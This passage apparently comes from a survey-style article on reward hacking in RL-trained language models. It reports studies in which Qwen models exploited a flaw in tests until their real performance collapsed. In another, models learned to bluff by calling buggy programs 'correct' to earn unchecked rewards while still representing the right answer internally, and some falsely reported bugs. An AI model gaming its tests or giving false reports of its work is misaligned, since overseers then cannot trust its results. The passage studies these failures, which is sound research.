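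Model families can behave differently even after the same fine-tuning. In another study from the survey, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on solutions of which 1.2% exploited a flaw in the tests. During RL, two Qwen models soon exploited the flaw so heavily that their real performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, exploited it little or not at all. Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned the exploit.

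This doesn't make Llama safer in general. A model may avoid an exploit because it is too weak to find it, and that protection would disappear as the model improved. Llama was also less robust to random errors in the reward. In Lv et al. (2025), Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% did. Of the survey's 46 RL training studies, 44 used Qwen, so there is little evidence about other model families.

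### When RL rewards bluffing

Greater skill can also make a model more honest. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied rewards given for claims nobody checks. For example, a model may have to judge whether a program works. If it answers "buggy," it has to give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. If it answers "correct," the checker can't confirm the claim, but the model is rewarded anyway, so falsely calling a buggy program "correct" always earns the reward.

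Let b be the payment for the bluff, r the payment for a valid counterexample, and p the chance that the model's counterexample is valid. An honest attempt then pays more on average if

$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1$$

In one experiment with logic puzzles, r was 1.39 times b. The starting model succeeded in 66% of its honest attempts, which gives a ratio of 0.92, and a version with extra training succeeded in 77%, which gives 1.07. Both gave the honest answer about 95% of the time before RL with this reward, but they behaved very differently after it. A run counted as staying honest if the model still gave the honest answer in at least 60% of cases at the end. None of the starting model's three runs met that threshold, with final rates of 20% to 47%. All three runs from the version with extra training met it, with final rates of 78% to 82%.

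The simple ratio leaves out the effect of programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and learning to give it also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore use a fuller condition for whether a single training step increases honesty:

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa$$

Here p̃ is the success rate on problems where the model still gives both answers, and κ is the strength of the pull from the correct programs. This pull is strong at first and weakens as the model settles on the right answer for those programs. Some runs therefore move toward bluffing early and then recover.

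The success rate also changes during training, which explains the "race" in the title. At a starting ratio of 0.95, honest attempts at first became rarer but more accurate, and all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. A control rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so becoming more accurate brought no extra reward. All four control runs collapsed into bluffing.

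Increasing the reward for honest attempts helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, two code models began to report bugs that weren't there and labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

Models that collapsed into bluffing on the logic puzzles still represented the right answer internally. A simple classifier was trained before RL to read the right answer from the model's activations, and its scores still separated the two kinds of puzzle almost perfectly in the collapsed models. RL had changed the models' reports much more than their internal representations.

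All the models in this study were small and already instruction-tuned, and the higher success rate came from extra RL rather than from different pretraining. That RL also weakened the second model's tendency toward the unchecked answer, so the higher success rate may not be the only reason the model stayed honest. If success rate is the main cause, a developer could make bluffing less likely by improving a base model's skill at the task, without adding text about honesty.
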